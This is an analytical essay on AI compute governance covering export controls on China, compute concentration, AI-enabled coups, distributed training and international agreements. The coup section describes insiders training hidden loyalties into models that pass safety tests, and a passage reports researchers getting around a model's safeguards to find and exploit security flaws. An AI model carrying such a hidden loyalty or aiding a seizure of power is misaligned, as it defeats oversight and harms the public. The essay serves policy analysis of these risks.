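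A simple calculation shows what the November rule might cost China. If a country's stock of chips grows by a factor g each year and it suddenly loses a share s, its stock falls back to the level of an earlier date:

years lost = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln g

| Loss | If the stock doubles each year | If it grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access (24%) | 4.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Remote access and smuggling (46%) | 10.7 months | 6.2 months |

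The loss from the rule itself should be smaller than the figure in the first row, because some rental falls under the exemption or the size trigger, and officials may grant licences. People in the industry told the Journal that some operators with only Chinese customers may also smuggle their chips into China. But China's stock would grow more slowly afterwards if the same routes had supplied much of its growth. Individual companies also differ widely from the average. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

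### What the controls caused

The reported delays are weaker evidence of the rule's effect than they seem. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November, and Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule. By then, the rule had been in force for a week, and existing data centres had until February to get a licence. The rule is therefore unlikely to explain most of the delay up to that point, unless suppliers had withdrawn early. One source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but this is a forecast, as is the warning about Moonshot.

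Anthropic also said in September that it had disrupted attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, to distil its models without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the disruption to slow post-training and intermediate releases first, and the loss of rented compute to affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design.

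American and Chinese researchers estimate that American models are about six months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Journal. The controls probably account for part of this lead, but American companies also started earlier with large language models and spent far more on them, so they would have had some lead without the controls. The estimate also describes a period in which nearly half of China's compute may have come through rental and smuggling, so it is weak evidence of how controls without these loopholes would work.

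It is just as hard to say how much the controls have helped China's chip industry, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. Beijing had already made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the first controls. The controls gave Chinese AI developers a much stronger reason to buy domestic chips, which earlier subsidies could not easily do. But they also denied Chinese factories some of the machines needed to make those chips.

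The February deadline may provide better evidence. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot slows down much more than Zhipu in 2027, the loss of rented chips is a more likely cause than the measures against distillation, which affected both. Licences for H200 sales could still make the comparison less clear.

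### Whether a larger lead buys caution

A developer with a lead can use some of it for safety. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader can wait for up to six months and still be first. Anthropic's roughly six-week postponement of its latest pre-training run would use about a quarter of that time. A company with a one-year lead could make several such delays. Having fewer frontier developers would also make limits easier to negotiate and reduce the chance that a careless developer is the first to build something dangerous.

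A serious weakness of this argument is that an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. If one is a month ahead of the other, slowing Zhipu by half a year does not give either of them more time. Export controls start to allow more caution once the leading American companies slow down together, through an agreement or a law. Their lead over the Chinese follower then limits how long they can wait, and MIRI estimates that lead at only about six months.

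There is also no sign in American policy that the lead is meant to allow time for safety work. Sullivan wanted the lead to be as large as possible, and the November rule is meant to deny compute to adversaries. A government that treats every month of its lead as a strategic asset will probably resist giving up six months for safety tests.

The case against the controls is that they may make the race harder to stop, because a treaty like MIRI's would need the cooperation of the Chinese government, which the controls are meant to hold back. China's foreign ministry responded on 17 November that the United States was stretching the concept of national security too far and interfering in China's trade and technology cooperation with other countries. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the rule broke agreements between the two governments and that China would take the "necessary measures" to defend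 its interests. The rule took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in China.

The controls could also weaken American leverage over Chinese developers. Kyle Chan expects the performance gap to widen at first, but thinks the move to Chinese hardware could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Each developer that learns to train on Huawei's Ascend chips depends less on the few companies through which Washington can act. Verification would also become harder, because American law can require location checks on Nvidia's chips but not on Huawei's.

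Defenders of the controls can reply that China would have built its own supply chain anyway, and that equipment controls slow this down. The strength of this reply depends a good deal on when AI systems become dangerous. Ansari expects control over chipmaking to spread to more countries by about 2032 to 2036. If AI systems become dangerous before then, a few months' delay now may be worth more than leverage in the next decade. If they become dangerous later, the United States may have used its leverage too early. On present evidence, the controls probably give American developers a somewhat longer lead for the next year or two, but nothing requires those developers to use the extra time to be cautious.

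### When the danger is at the leading company

In a sudden takeover, the dangerous system would most likely appear first at the company with the best models and the most compute. Export controls do not restrict that company, and they may help it by freeing up chips that Chinese customers can no longer rent. The Journal reports that data-centre operators in Southeast Asia are looking for American customers and may cut prices to attract them. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major customer was ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by the middle of 2027. The November rule could therefore move compute from developers six months behind the frontier to developers at the frontier.

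A software intelligence explosion would also make the followers less important. At ten times today's pace, the leader would make five years of progress in the six months that a follower needs to reach the leader's starting point. By then, the leader would already have either kept or lost control of its systems. Delaying the follower by another six months would affect the outcome only by reducing the pressure on the leader to hurry.

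The follower might still catch up at once by stealing the leader's weights. Its chip supply would then matter again, because it would determine how many copies the follower could run. A country that had lost 24% of its compute could run 24% fewer copies, a small reduction if the original number is in the millions.

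## Concentrated compute and concentrated power

Export controls, training licences and cluster limits tend to reduce the number of organisations that can build the most capable AI. With fewer developers, there are fewer chances for one of them to make a catastrophic mistake. But each developer also has fewer rivals that could expose its conduct or resist if it tried to seize power.

### Accidents and seizures of power

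If each of n developers has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the total is about 6% for three developers and 45% for thirty. By this calculation, a single developer would be safer than three.

The formula assumes that developers don't influence each other, which is unrealistic. If they race, each may cut its safety tests short, so p rises with n. If racing raises the risk from each of thirty developers from 2% to 3%, the total reaches 60%. Shared methods lower the total. The leading companies train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one model may be present in all of them. If half of each developer's 2% comes from a single shared flaw, the total is 4% for three developers and 27% for thirty. A shared flaw might do more damage, though, because no unaffected system would be available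 to help.

The formula also leaves out how much compute each developer has. If thirty developers split the compute that three had before, and p falls proportionally, to 0.2%, the total risk stays at about 6%. The risk would then depend on the total compute in use and hardly at all on the number of developers.

Most importantly, the calculation leaves out the danger that a developer, or a government that controls one, uses AI to take power. Suppose a sole developer has a 20% or 60% chance of doing this or helping someone else do it, and that this chance is inversely proportional to the number of developers. These invented figures show how adding developers reduces this danger while increasing the other.

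| Developers | Accident only | Accident or seizure of power, starting from 20% | Accident or seizure of power, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 22% | 61% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 25% |
| 6 | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| 30 | 45% | 46% | 47% |

The total is lowest with three developers in one case and six in the other. Nobody knows either probability well enough to recommend a specific number of developers, but the table suggests that keeping the number as low as possible is safe only if a seizure of power is very unlikely.

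### Who holds the compute

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the other four companies.

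AI developers often use chips that other companies own, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The shares below are of the 20 million total.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | OpenAI | 1.74 million | 9% |
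| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 8% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% | Anthropic | 1.19 million | 6% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 5% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 3% |

The figures for developers are rough. Google DeepMind's could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between research, advertising and cloud customers. Another estimate from Epoch AI counts only chips in operation and puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15%, with the five developers together probably still below half. They may hold a much larger share within a few years. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

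OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Anthropic's main suppliers are Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both also have their own AI laboratories. A cloud company could therefore stop a customer that was preparing something dangerous, but it could also use the same power against a competitor.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) set out the main argument in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that nobody can take or hold a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials to follow orders and engineers to keep things running, and many coups have failed because such people refused.

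If AI systems can do this work, the leader needs far fewer willing people. Chan and colleagues make the same point about automating important state functions. Whether the AI would refuse an illegal order depends on how its makers trained it and who can change its instructions. A head of state could demand military systems that obey him personally. Senior staff at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model. That model might pass safety tests and spread to the army, the ministries and the companies that buy it.

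A small group might also have sole access to the best AI systems, especially during a software intelligence explosion, when the leading developer could be far ahead of everyone else. The group could use these systems to plan strategy, find security holes or design weapons, while outsiders had no comparable help. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways it could then gain power. It could take over existing armed forces, build its own with automated weapons, or win office legally and then dismantle the courts, elections and press that limit its power.

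Compute matters most for exclusive access, because it determines how many copies of a model the group can run. If one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, as estimated earlier, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could match about 3.5 million experts working at once. A parliament that rented 1,000 H100s would have the equivalent of 2,000 experts. Even if both used the same model, the parliament could hardly check everything OpenAI did.

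Compute matters less for hidden loyalties. A few insiders could add a hidden loyalty to a model during an ordinary training run, and customers would supply the compute to run the model. A limit on how many chips a developer may hold would not prevent this.

The argument depends on several uncertain steps. Automated weapons need factories, and somebody may leak the plan while it still involves people. Other countries would also notice a large military build-up. But Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who expect a state to gain a decisive lead may threaten it or attack first. They argue that existing checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform the others.

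### Rules that favour one company

Governments are meant to prevent such a seizure, but compute rules could also help them carry one out. Chan and colleagues, who support limits on the pace of AI research, warn that badly designed limits could let a government slow every developer except a favoured company. The government could do this without openly breaking the rules, by approving the favoured company's training runs in a day and taking five weeks over everyone else's. During a software intelligence explosion, a five-week delay could set a developer back by as much progress as the field now makes in a year.

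In June 2026, the US government showed how much leverage it has over a single supplier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that the department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell Americans from foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

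The government had a plausible reason. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, as the apparent trigger. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's compute and develops its own models. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in the episode, said he did not know the motive.

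The legal basis was much weaker than the security concern. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat a model as an export-controlled item, or online access to it as an export. The department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. One of the powers it invoked concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered foreigners from every country, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, and a customer with staff in Canada sued.

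On 26 June, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. Another developer released its new models the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

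None of this proves that the government wanted to harm Anthropic or help a competitor, but relations were already poor. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) notes that the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March. Because the letter was private, outsiders could not check whether the government would have treated another company's model the same way, so they could not easily tell a sincere safety measure from favouritism.

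The Commerce Department restricted a model in this case, and control over compute would give it even more power. The letter still allowed Anthropic's American staff to use both models for research. An order to the few cloud companies that supply Anthropic could have stopped that research too.

### Dividing control over compute

One remedy is to require several parties to approve a large training run. Sastry and colleagues list this "multiparty control" among the ways to enforce compute rules, although the hardware for a cryptographic version doesn't exist yet. Suppose five parties hold keys and three must agree before a run can start. If each has a 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is 6%. Requiring all five to agree would lower this to 0.03%. But if each keyholder also had a 20% chance of refusing a safe run, requiring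 all five would block 67% of safe runs, compared with 6% under the three-of-five rule.

These figures again assume that the keyholders are independent. Five officials whom the same president can dismiss amount to one keyholder. Suitable keyholders might be a regulator, a court, a committee of the legislature with opposition members, and perhaps an allied government. Control over training would not be enough, because a group would seize power by using a finished model. The keyholders would also need a say in the largest uses of inference, including military uses.

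Audits of the largest holders could start sooner. The ten entries in the table above belong to eight corporate groups, few enough for permanent inspectors to cover. Chan and colleagues mention one model, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks. Inspectors could check who has access to the strongest internal models, how much compute each project gets, and whether anyone can give instructions that leave no record. Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to look for hidden loyalties, but this would require much deeper access to the training process, and present methods might not find them. Inspectors who reported only to the president would do little to prevent an abuse by the president, so the legislature would need their reports as well.

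A limit on any one holder's share of compute is hard to set. Competition law offers one yardstick. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the squares of the companies' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. The five largest owners of compute contribute about 1,200 and smaller ones add little, so this market is below the threshold. But that measure is designed to protect customers from high prices. A 10% cap on use would still have allowed a developer 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any of the five was using according to median estimates. A company with much better algorithms could also outperform all the others while using far less compute than the cap allows.

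Governments could instead increase the number of compute holders by funding public compute. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing compute within and between countries as an option, and Chan and colleagues suggest allocating it to safety research and other beneficial work. At $30,000 per H100, the chips alone for 5% of the world's compute stock at the end of 2025 would have cost about $30 billion. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, that share falls to 1.5% within a year unless the government keeps buying.

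Public ownership also helps only if the government can't decide alone who gets to use the machines. The same applies to a joint AI megaproject, which Sastry and colleagues also list as an option. Merging all frontier development into one project would reduce racing, but whoever controlled the project could then control all frontier development. The project would need divided control from the start, because the people in charge later would have strong reasons to resist sharing power.

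Published rules for licences would address the favouritism problem most directly. They could set technical criteria and decision deadlines, and require written reasons that a court can review. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department could use an existing export category for newly controlled items to publish criteria for the models that concern it. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the government's standards for evaluating models were apparently classified and should probably be public. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, even though the company had just lost access to its own product.

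Published criteria can slow the response to a new danger, particularly if a company can design its model to fall just outside them. An emergency order that lapses after two weeks unless a court renews it would allow fast action and still limit abuse. Under that rule, the restrictions on Fable 5 would have ended on 26 June unless the department had persuaded a judge to extend them.

### Wide distribution as a safeguard

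Some people argue that the safeguard is wide distribution of AI, rather than a safe number of developers. In their view, no single group can use AI to overpower the rest if millions of people and thousands of organisations have capable models. A court can examine the government's claims with a model as good as the government's, and a company can find holes in its own defences before an attacker does. Chan and colleagues partly agree, writing that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. They cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by only four months.

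The main reply is that access to a model does not give people equal compute to run it. OpenAI and a university with 16 H100s can download the same weights, but OpenAI could run about 100,000 times as many copies. The four-month lag would also matter much more in a software intelligence explosion.

Distribution works best where defence can keep up with attack. In computer security, AI can speed up both. In biology, it can help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. If thousands of groups can design a dangerous virus, their equal strength protects nobody, and the calculation for thirty developers is relevant again.

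It therefore seems better to spread the use of strong models more widely than the ability to train or modify them. Courts, legislatures, opposition parties and journalists could get the same models as the government at the same time, with safeguards against the most dangerous uses. Chan and colleagues similarly want citizens to have timely access to AI that helps them detect and challenge unlawful conduct. This access would need legal protection, because people who use a model through its developer can lose access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June.

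## Compute rules when many states and firms hold frontier hardware

A national legislature can divide control over compute among regulators, courts and auditors. Nobody has that authority across countries, and a state with its own chips can ignore rules it never accepted. How well an international rule works therefore depends on how many states and firms have enough hardware to build a dangerous model, and on whether the others would notice if one of them did.

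### Where the compute is

Most AI compute is still in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up there, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself), and the remaining 18% or so in other countries.

Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but this Epoch AI figure excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding that median brings China's share to about 8% of the world total, reasonably close to the customs estimate.

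According to Barnett, the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. The largest of these differ greatly in capacity. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

The five biggest American owners have increased their share of compute since early 2024, so ownership is becoming more concentrated. But the number of chips elsewhere is also growing quickly, as Pilz and colleagues found for smaller countries in 2025. If the 18% share applies to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, countries other than the United States and China had 3.6 million. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth assumed earlier, they would have about 12 million a year later, even if their share stayed the same.

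### Why a small percentage can be a lot of compute

A government that monitored 99% of the world's chips might think it had the problem under control. One per cent of 20 million is 200,000, and at 40% utilisation each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP is:

10²⁶ / (200,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

The 20 million figure is for chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, which would lengthen the time needed to deliver 10²⁶ FLOP to 18 days. But the 20 million figure is a year old. If the stock grew 3.3-fold in 2026, it is now about 66 million, and the same percentage of it would deliver 10²⁶ FLOP in four days.

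| Unmonitored share | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP with 20 million chips | With 66 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10 days | 3 days |
| 1% | 2 weeks | 4 days |
| 0.1% | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.01% | 4 years | 14 months |

The times could be even shorter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers in training, and chips usually process these about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But the margins of error for most chip types span a factor of about two, and the calculation treats all the unmonitored chips as one machine, though they might belong to hundreds of owners. The smuggled chips in China, for example, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four days if one organisation controlled all of them, which is unlikely.

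A target such as "99% of chips" is of little use unless it also specifies how many chips may go missing and how many one owner may gather. For a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI agreement, the tolerable number is very small, because about 80 hidden H100s could reach the limit in a year.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, including the dispersal of chips. He puts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

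| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | – |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can survive on their own | – | – |
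| Politics | – | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence |

According to Barnett, eight of these pathways can lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. That model can then leak or spread, and its existence makes research restrictions harder to maintain because AI may now be able to do the research.

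Other pathways are feedback loops. If owners learn to defeat chip monitoring, governments stop trusting each other's inspections and may refuse to admit inspectors. Each refusal makes missing chips harder to find, which gives other governments another reason to refuse. AI companies can also use their influence to build public support for AI, and wider dependence on AI gives them more influence.

The "reversible" label can be too reassuring. A new president could admit the inspectors whom a predecessor turned away, but refusal is also one of the eight direct causes of a dangerous model, so it might already have led to an irreversible event by then. Barnett's ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he works for MIRI, which favours a halt. The links between pathways seem more useful than the ratings, because they suggest where an early failure would do the most damage.

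The prospect of a ban could make it harder to enforce, because states may stockpile chips beforehand and may refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. Barnett sees no reliable way for a government to know when too many chips have spread, so he recommends acting early.

One of his cheaper suggestions is to sell fewer chips directly to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. Many people could then use AI compute while the chips stayed in a few large data centres. Foreign customers might reasonably object, since Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June and governments abroad now have good reason to want hardware that Washington can't disconnect. Customers will be more eager to buy their own chips if the host country uses its control often.

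### Training spread over many small sites

Scattered chips matter more if a developer can combine them. In distributed training, separate sites each do part of the job and exchange results over the internet, less often than chips in a single data centre would. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed existing legal thresholds this way, though much less efficiently than in a single data centre.

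No developer is known to have done this secretly at such a scale, and the simulation extrapolates from smaller published experiments. But the finding weakens the assumption that a frontier training run needs a building visible from space. Rahman and Barnett suggest several countermeasures, which work best together.

Rahman would require registration above a certain amount of memory as well as above a certain computing speed. A site that trains a model has to hold the model's weights in fast memory, along with working values that take up even more space, so an unregistered site with little memory could train only a small model by itself. A larger model would have to be split between sites, which would then need to exchange data much more often. The drawback is that running a large model also takes a lot of memory, so the rule would cover hospitals and universities that run large models but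 never train any.

**Registration and chip tracking.** A register of clusters is useful mainly when combined with a register of chips. Inspectors could then see, for example, that 40 companies with the same director each bought slightly less hardware than the limit, and investigate them.

**Financial records.** Splitting a project between many sites hides its power use but creates more invoices, leases and bank transfers for chips, buildings and electricity. Forensic accountants could trace these back to a common source, at least in countries whose banks cooperate.

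**Whistleblowers.** Each site needs workers to install and repair equipment, though they may not know what the equipment is for. A reward would encourage those who suspect a violation to report it.

Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns in data traffic, but a capable adversary could probably disguise them.

Spreading a hidden project across more sites gives investigators more chances to find it. If a project has 50 sites and investigators have a 3% chance of finding each one in a year, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one. However, Rahman points out that they may be unable to prove that a small site belongs to a larger training run. The first discovery is therefore likely to begin an investigation, and the project might finish before it is complete.

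### Four ways to govern many holders

The main proposals differ in whose consent they require.

| Approach | Who must join | What a defector gains | How others might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with mutual inspection | The United States and China first, then nearly every other state | A lead over rivals that have stopped | Inspections, power use, informants, espionage |
| Supply coalition | The countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them | A member gains sales; an outsider gains chips | Production records, customs data |
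| Deterrence | Nobody formally, but rivals must be able to sabotage each other's projects | Possibly a decisive advantage, if its project survives | Intelligence services |
| Plan A | The United States and China, which then regulate chips everywhere | Whatever it can do with untracked chips | Registers, inspections, open research |

### A treaty with mutual inspection

In the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two largest powers to attract nearly every other state. It could offer security and access to AI for permitted uses, and impose sanctions or visa bans on states that refused to join. As a last resort, it would disrupt their AI development by other means. To find existing chips, members would use sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, surprise inspections and intelligence from their spies.

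The START treaties are a precedent for inspections between enemies, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites. Computations are harder to count than missiles, though, and inspectors could copy the AI models they are sent to check, which was not a risk with missiles.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, argues that two rivals may have more reason to keep such an agreement than people assume. In one of his examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To see what follows, give a world led by your country a value of 1, extinction a value of 0 and a world led by the rival a value of v. Suppose that the world that results if neither rushes is worth the midpoint of 1 and v. If the rival holds back, your options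 are worth:

rushing = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

holding back = 0.9 × (1 + v) / 2

Holding back is better if v is above 0.11, so a country would keep the agreement as long as its rival did, unless it thought a world led by the rival was nearly as bad as extinction. If the rival rushes, rushing is better too, since it gives the country some chance of being first. It is therefore stable for both countries to hold back and also for both to rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rush whatever the other did.

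The example assumes that both governments believe the risk is real. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't may rush regardless, and the problem grows with the number of players. If each government has an independent 10% chance of being a sceptic, the chance that none is a sceptic is 81% with two governments but only 53% with six.

Barnett also doubts that a deal between the United States and China would be enough in a more multipolar world, where fewer states follow either of them. Adding powerful states to the executive council would give them a reason to join, but every new veto would make it harder to change the rules quickly.

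### A coalition that controls supply

Carlsmith describes an "entente" that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. Backed by military superiority, it would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that accepted its rules.

Compute governance needs few member countries because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea already have most of the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. But one defector can do a lot of damage, and governments have a reason to defect, since one that tolerates smuggling earns money while everyone else bears the risk.

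Trade records can reveal some chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But the figures show only that the two countries' records don't match, and the mismatch appeared after the chips had arrived.

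The coalition's hold over outsiders should last at least a few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. But Nvidia's output is large and growing, so even 1% of it could be enough for a frontier training run.

Like today's export controls, a supply coalition does not slow its own members' AI development, and in Amodei's version they develop AI faster, at least at first. Carlsmith notes that the coalition could later use its position to impose safety rules on everyone, but other countries would have to trust it to follow them itself.

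### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put some hope in a less formal arrangement, in which states hold back because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to give one of them dominance. Sabotage could mean a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, a physical attack on the data centre. Carlsmith sees an advantage in this arrangement, because it could develop out of existing rivalries without a treaty. But he considers it dangerously unstable, since it fails as soon as one side can defend its projects effectively.

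It also becomes riskier as the number of powers grows, because more pairs might misread each other. Two powers form one pair, while six form 15. If each pair had a 2% chance a year of attacking because of a false alarm, six powers would have a 26% chance of at least one such attack. Distributed training would make the threat less credible, because a state can't easily destroy hundreds of small sites that it hasn't found. Research into better algorithms would give it almost nothing to attack.

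Deterrence may be more useful as support for a treaty. Carlsmith suggests that states could deliberately build approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack. A state that expelled inspectors would then risk losing its best hardware before it could use it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines a treaty with control of supply. The non-profit, which earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*, calls its new scenario Plan A because it recommends a course of action. In the scenario, American and Chinese restrictions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as slowing development until the world is ready, since the group does not think people can prevent it altogether.

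Plan A allows much more AI development than the MIRI agreement. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI advances rapidly in the early 2030s. When it reaches the level of human geniuses in the mid-2030s, governments pause development for safety research, then let companies deploy millions of such systems.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets out hardware rules under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and admit inspectors. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. Data centres would need strong protection against cyberattacks, and their chips would eventually run software that lets either the United States or China halt the chips' work at any time.

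The two countries would track 98.5% of chips, but the other 1.5% could deliver 10²⁶ FLOP within days if one project controlled it (see the table of unmonitored shares). That project could soon have the best model in the world under a strict ban, whereas under Plan A it would compete with legal developers that use far more compute and keep improving, so a defector gains less from hiding chips. However, Plan A also moves the world much closer to superintelligence, and a smaller jump from there could be catastrophic.

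Plan A's technical schedule looks optimistic. It allows one to two years to develop verification that works without trust, but Ansari cites 18 months to 4 years for on-chip mechanisms alone and rates remote shutdown that other states would accept as speculative. Plan A also assumes that nobody will be able to build untrackable compute for about ten years. If it took only five, the agreement would fail around the time it was supposed to produce results.

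Critics focus on the plan's politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it only half a deal because it details how governments would see all compute but not how they would make decisions. This is a serious omission if two rivals disagree about whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that an American president could quickly take control of the laboratories and commit the country to the deal for a decade. He adds that Beijing sees AI as a way to strengthen the state at home, so limiting China's position abroad would not stop power from concentrating within the country.

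Other countries also have reason to object, because two foreign governments could switch off a data centre in Brazil or India while the host government might not be able to.

### A few years of restraint, and what they would cost

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-threatening AI for at least a few years, mainly because frontier development needs so much specialised hardware. He does not consider current politics a decisive objection, because governments may become far more willing to act once AI visibly transforms the world. For example, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people to fight the Second World War.

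Secret research limits how long restraint could last. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling three- to tenfold a year, a secret project with a hundredth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in about two to four years. A pause would probably slow research, because fewer people could run large experiments, so Carlsmith's few years remain plausible, though decades seem much less so.

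Detecting research is also harder than detecting chips. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned it, and a small team of programmers needs far less equipment. Carlsmith warns that the surveillance needed to rule out such a team everywhere would be frightening in itself, much more so than inspecting data centres.

It is also hard to end a pause safely without exposing developers' methods to rivals. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's safety case and keep its methods secret from competitors. An international body would employ people from rival states, and each government would assume that anything it showed them would reach a rival's secret laboratories. The leading state would then have to give up its advantage in algorithms to get permission to continue. A pause with no way to approve new models avoids this, but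 it gives countries less reason to join and makes it harder to use better AI for safety research.

During a pause in AI development, people die whom the technology might have saved. Carlsmith puts the yearly death rate at about 0.75% and the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year of delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points, counting only people alive today, or by more than 0.1 points, counting humanity's whole future. Suppose the first year of a pause reduces the risk by 2 points, and each later year by half as much as the one before. The pause should then last two years if only people alive today count, and five if humanity's whole future does.

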